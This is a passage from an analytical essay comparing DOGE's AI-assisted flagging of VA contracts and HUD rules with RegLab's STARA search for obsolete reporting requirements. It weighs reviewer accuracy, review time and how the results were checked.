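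This suggests that extra work for objectors does not make reviewers worse at the task overall, but does make them object less. Whether that is a problem depends on which mistake does more harm. For a contract that keeps hospital equipment safe, wrongly accepting a cancellation is much worse than wrongly questioning one. HUD employees had to write three or four sentences for every section they wanted to keep, which is more work than typing a number. The effect on them could therefore have been larger, although a civil servant defending a program has more reason to make the effort than an online worker checking a table.

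The type of mistake made a bigger difference than the extra work. Beck and colleagues found that workers caught 82 percent of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31 percent of those that required understanding the rules for what counted as an emission. A bonus for the most accurate workers didn't help. A stronger model would avoid most of the swapped digits but fewer of the conceptual mistakes. It would make fewer errors in total, but a reviewer might catch a smaller share of them.

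The order in which reviewers see information may also matter. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared designs that give users a recommendation with designs that have them weigh hypotheses. The recommendations made people more willing to say yes but no better at telling cases apart. The VA could have accounted for this by showing specialists a plain description of each contract and recording their view before revealing the label. Lavingia's list instead put the contracts labeled "munchable" at the top.

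Laboratory results may not carry over neatly to government offices. In a field experiment, Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, gave caseworkers at public employment agencies predictions of how long job seekers would stay unemployed, aiming to shift effort toward people at risk of long-term unemployment. The caseworkers changed their behavior, but not in the way the program intended.

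### Five minutes or an hour

A hypothetical example shows how much review time and the choice of reviewer could matter. Suppose a model flags 2,000 contracts for cancellation and is wrong about 200 of them. Suppose also that a reviewer could catch half of the mistakes by reading the contract, as with the ceiling lifts, but only someone who knows the hospital could catch the other half. None of these figures is an estimate of the real VA list.

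At five minutes per contract, the review takes 167 hours, or about four weeks for one person. If reviewers catch 80 percent of the visible mistakes and 30 percent of the others, roughly the rates that Beck and colleagues found for easy and hard errors, they save 110 useful contracts and cancel another 90.

At an hour per contract, which is enough time to read it and call the hospital, the review takes 2,000 hours, or 50 weeks for one person. If the longer review raises the catch rates to 95 and 80 percent, which is a guess, reviewers save 175 contracts and cancel 25. That is 65 more contracts saved, with about 28 extra working hours for each. The cost of that staff time looks low next to the VA's actual settlements, which averaged about $40,000 across 267 contracts, even before counting any harm to patients.

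Most of the benefit comes from the phone call. If someone in Washington spends the hour rereading the contract without calling anyone, the catch rate for the hidden mistakes might stay at 30 percent. Reviewers would then save 125 contracts, only 15 more than in the five-minute review, and spend over 1,800 more hours doing it.

The longer review would have taken one person fifty weeks, but the VA had nearly 500,000 employees. If 100 people who knew the contracts had split the work, each would have needed 20 hours. They could have finished in the 11 days between Lavingia's arrival and the 30-day order's deadline, if the VA had sent each contract to the right person promptly.

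### The case for using the tools

The same arithmetic supports Lavingia's main defense. Spending an hour on each of the VA's 76,000 contracts would occupy 38 people for a year, so a program that narrows them to 2,000 makes careful review feasible. If the model misses a wasteful contract, the VA is no worse off than before, and if it wrongly flags a useful one, a person can still correct the error. A rough first sort is therefore a reasonable use of an imperfect model, as long as the time it saves goes into the review. DOGE's timetables left little time for that review, and its staff at HUD promised to save time on both the search and the legal work that followed.

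Careful people also make mistakes. The Labor Department's lawyers overlooked self-employment programs, or laws allowing them, in five states, and the Los Angeles court approved debt judgments it should have rejected.

Defenders can also point out that Lavingia published his code. ProPublica's experts could comment on the prompt section by section, and anyone who disagreed with a criterion could find the sentence and propose a better one. Nobody can do that with an official's unspoken idea of what counts as consulting, or with the SweetREX prompts that HUD has withheld. This is an advantage of writing the rule down, but it would have helped more if Lavingia had published the prompt before running it and the VA had asked its hospitals for objections. Instead, he published the code in late March, around the deadline for finishing the review, without the labels it had given to particular contracts.

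### RegLab's search for outdated reports

RegLab has used STARA to find obsolete requirements in millions of words of law, a job that sounds much like DOGE's. It has mainly targeted reports that agencies must write for legislators, sometimes decades after anyone stopped reading them.

STARA splits a legal code into small pieces and attaches the headings, definitions and surrounding text that each piece needs. The user describes what to look for, with examples if possible, and a language model turns the description into detailed criteria. After a broad keyword filter, a model applies the criteria to each remaining piece and gives its reasons. When STARA was used to search San Francisco's laws for city commissions, city officials wrote the definition themselves. It covered boards, task forces and working groups, and listed exceptions, such as committees made up entirely of a commission's members.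 Lavingia's prompt had exceptions too, but there is no sign that VA specialists wrote them.

Surani and colleagues measured both how much their tool, STARA, missed and how often it was wrong. It found reporting requirements in 6,814 sections of the federal code, including 99.5 percent of the 1,449 on a list kept by the clerk of the House of Representatives. The researchers then read a random sample of 50 results and judged 96 percent of them correct. With a sample that small, the true figure could be anywhere from about 87 to 99 percent, and even at 96 percent, around 270 of the sections would be mistakes. The researchers were testing their own tool, but nobody has reported a check like this for either DOGE program.

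The bigger difference is that RegLab left people to decide which reports were worth keeping. STARA only looked for provisions that require a report. It found 528 required reports in San Francisco, according to *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025). The city attorney's office then asked departments which ones were obsolete, could be simpler or no longer served a purpose. The result was a 351-page proposal to delete or merge 36 percent of the requirements that the city had the power to amend. One of them required a report on newspaper racks every two years. City Attorney David Chiu said the code was so long that his office would probably never have attempted the project without the tool.

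The comparison somewhat favors RegLab, which had willing partners and no presidential deadline. Dropping a report on newspaper racks is also unlikely to hurt anyone, whereas ending a contract to inspect CT scanners might. And departments have an incentive to drop reports they find tedious, so someone should consult the legislators and members of the public who read them.

Other governments have since taken up the approach. Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Helping States Cut Through Decades of Red Tape* (2026) describes a search of 500 million words of law from all 50 states. In July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered agencies to remove outdated requirements, and agency staff are to use RegLab's data to review the reports they must produce. In Maryland, agencies identified 20 percent of their reports as candidates for elimination or merger. Maryland and San Francisco calculated their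 percentages after consulting the agencies that write the reports. DOGE, by contrast, announced before most agencies had looked at its list that half of all federal regulations could be eliminated.
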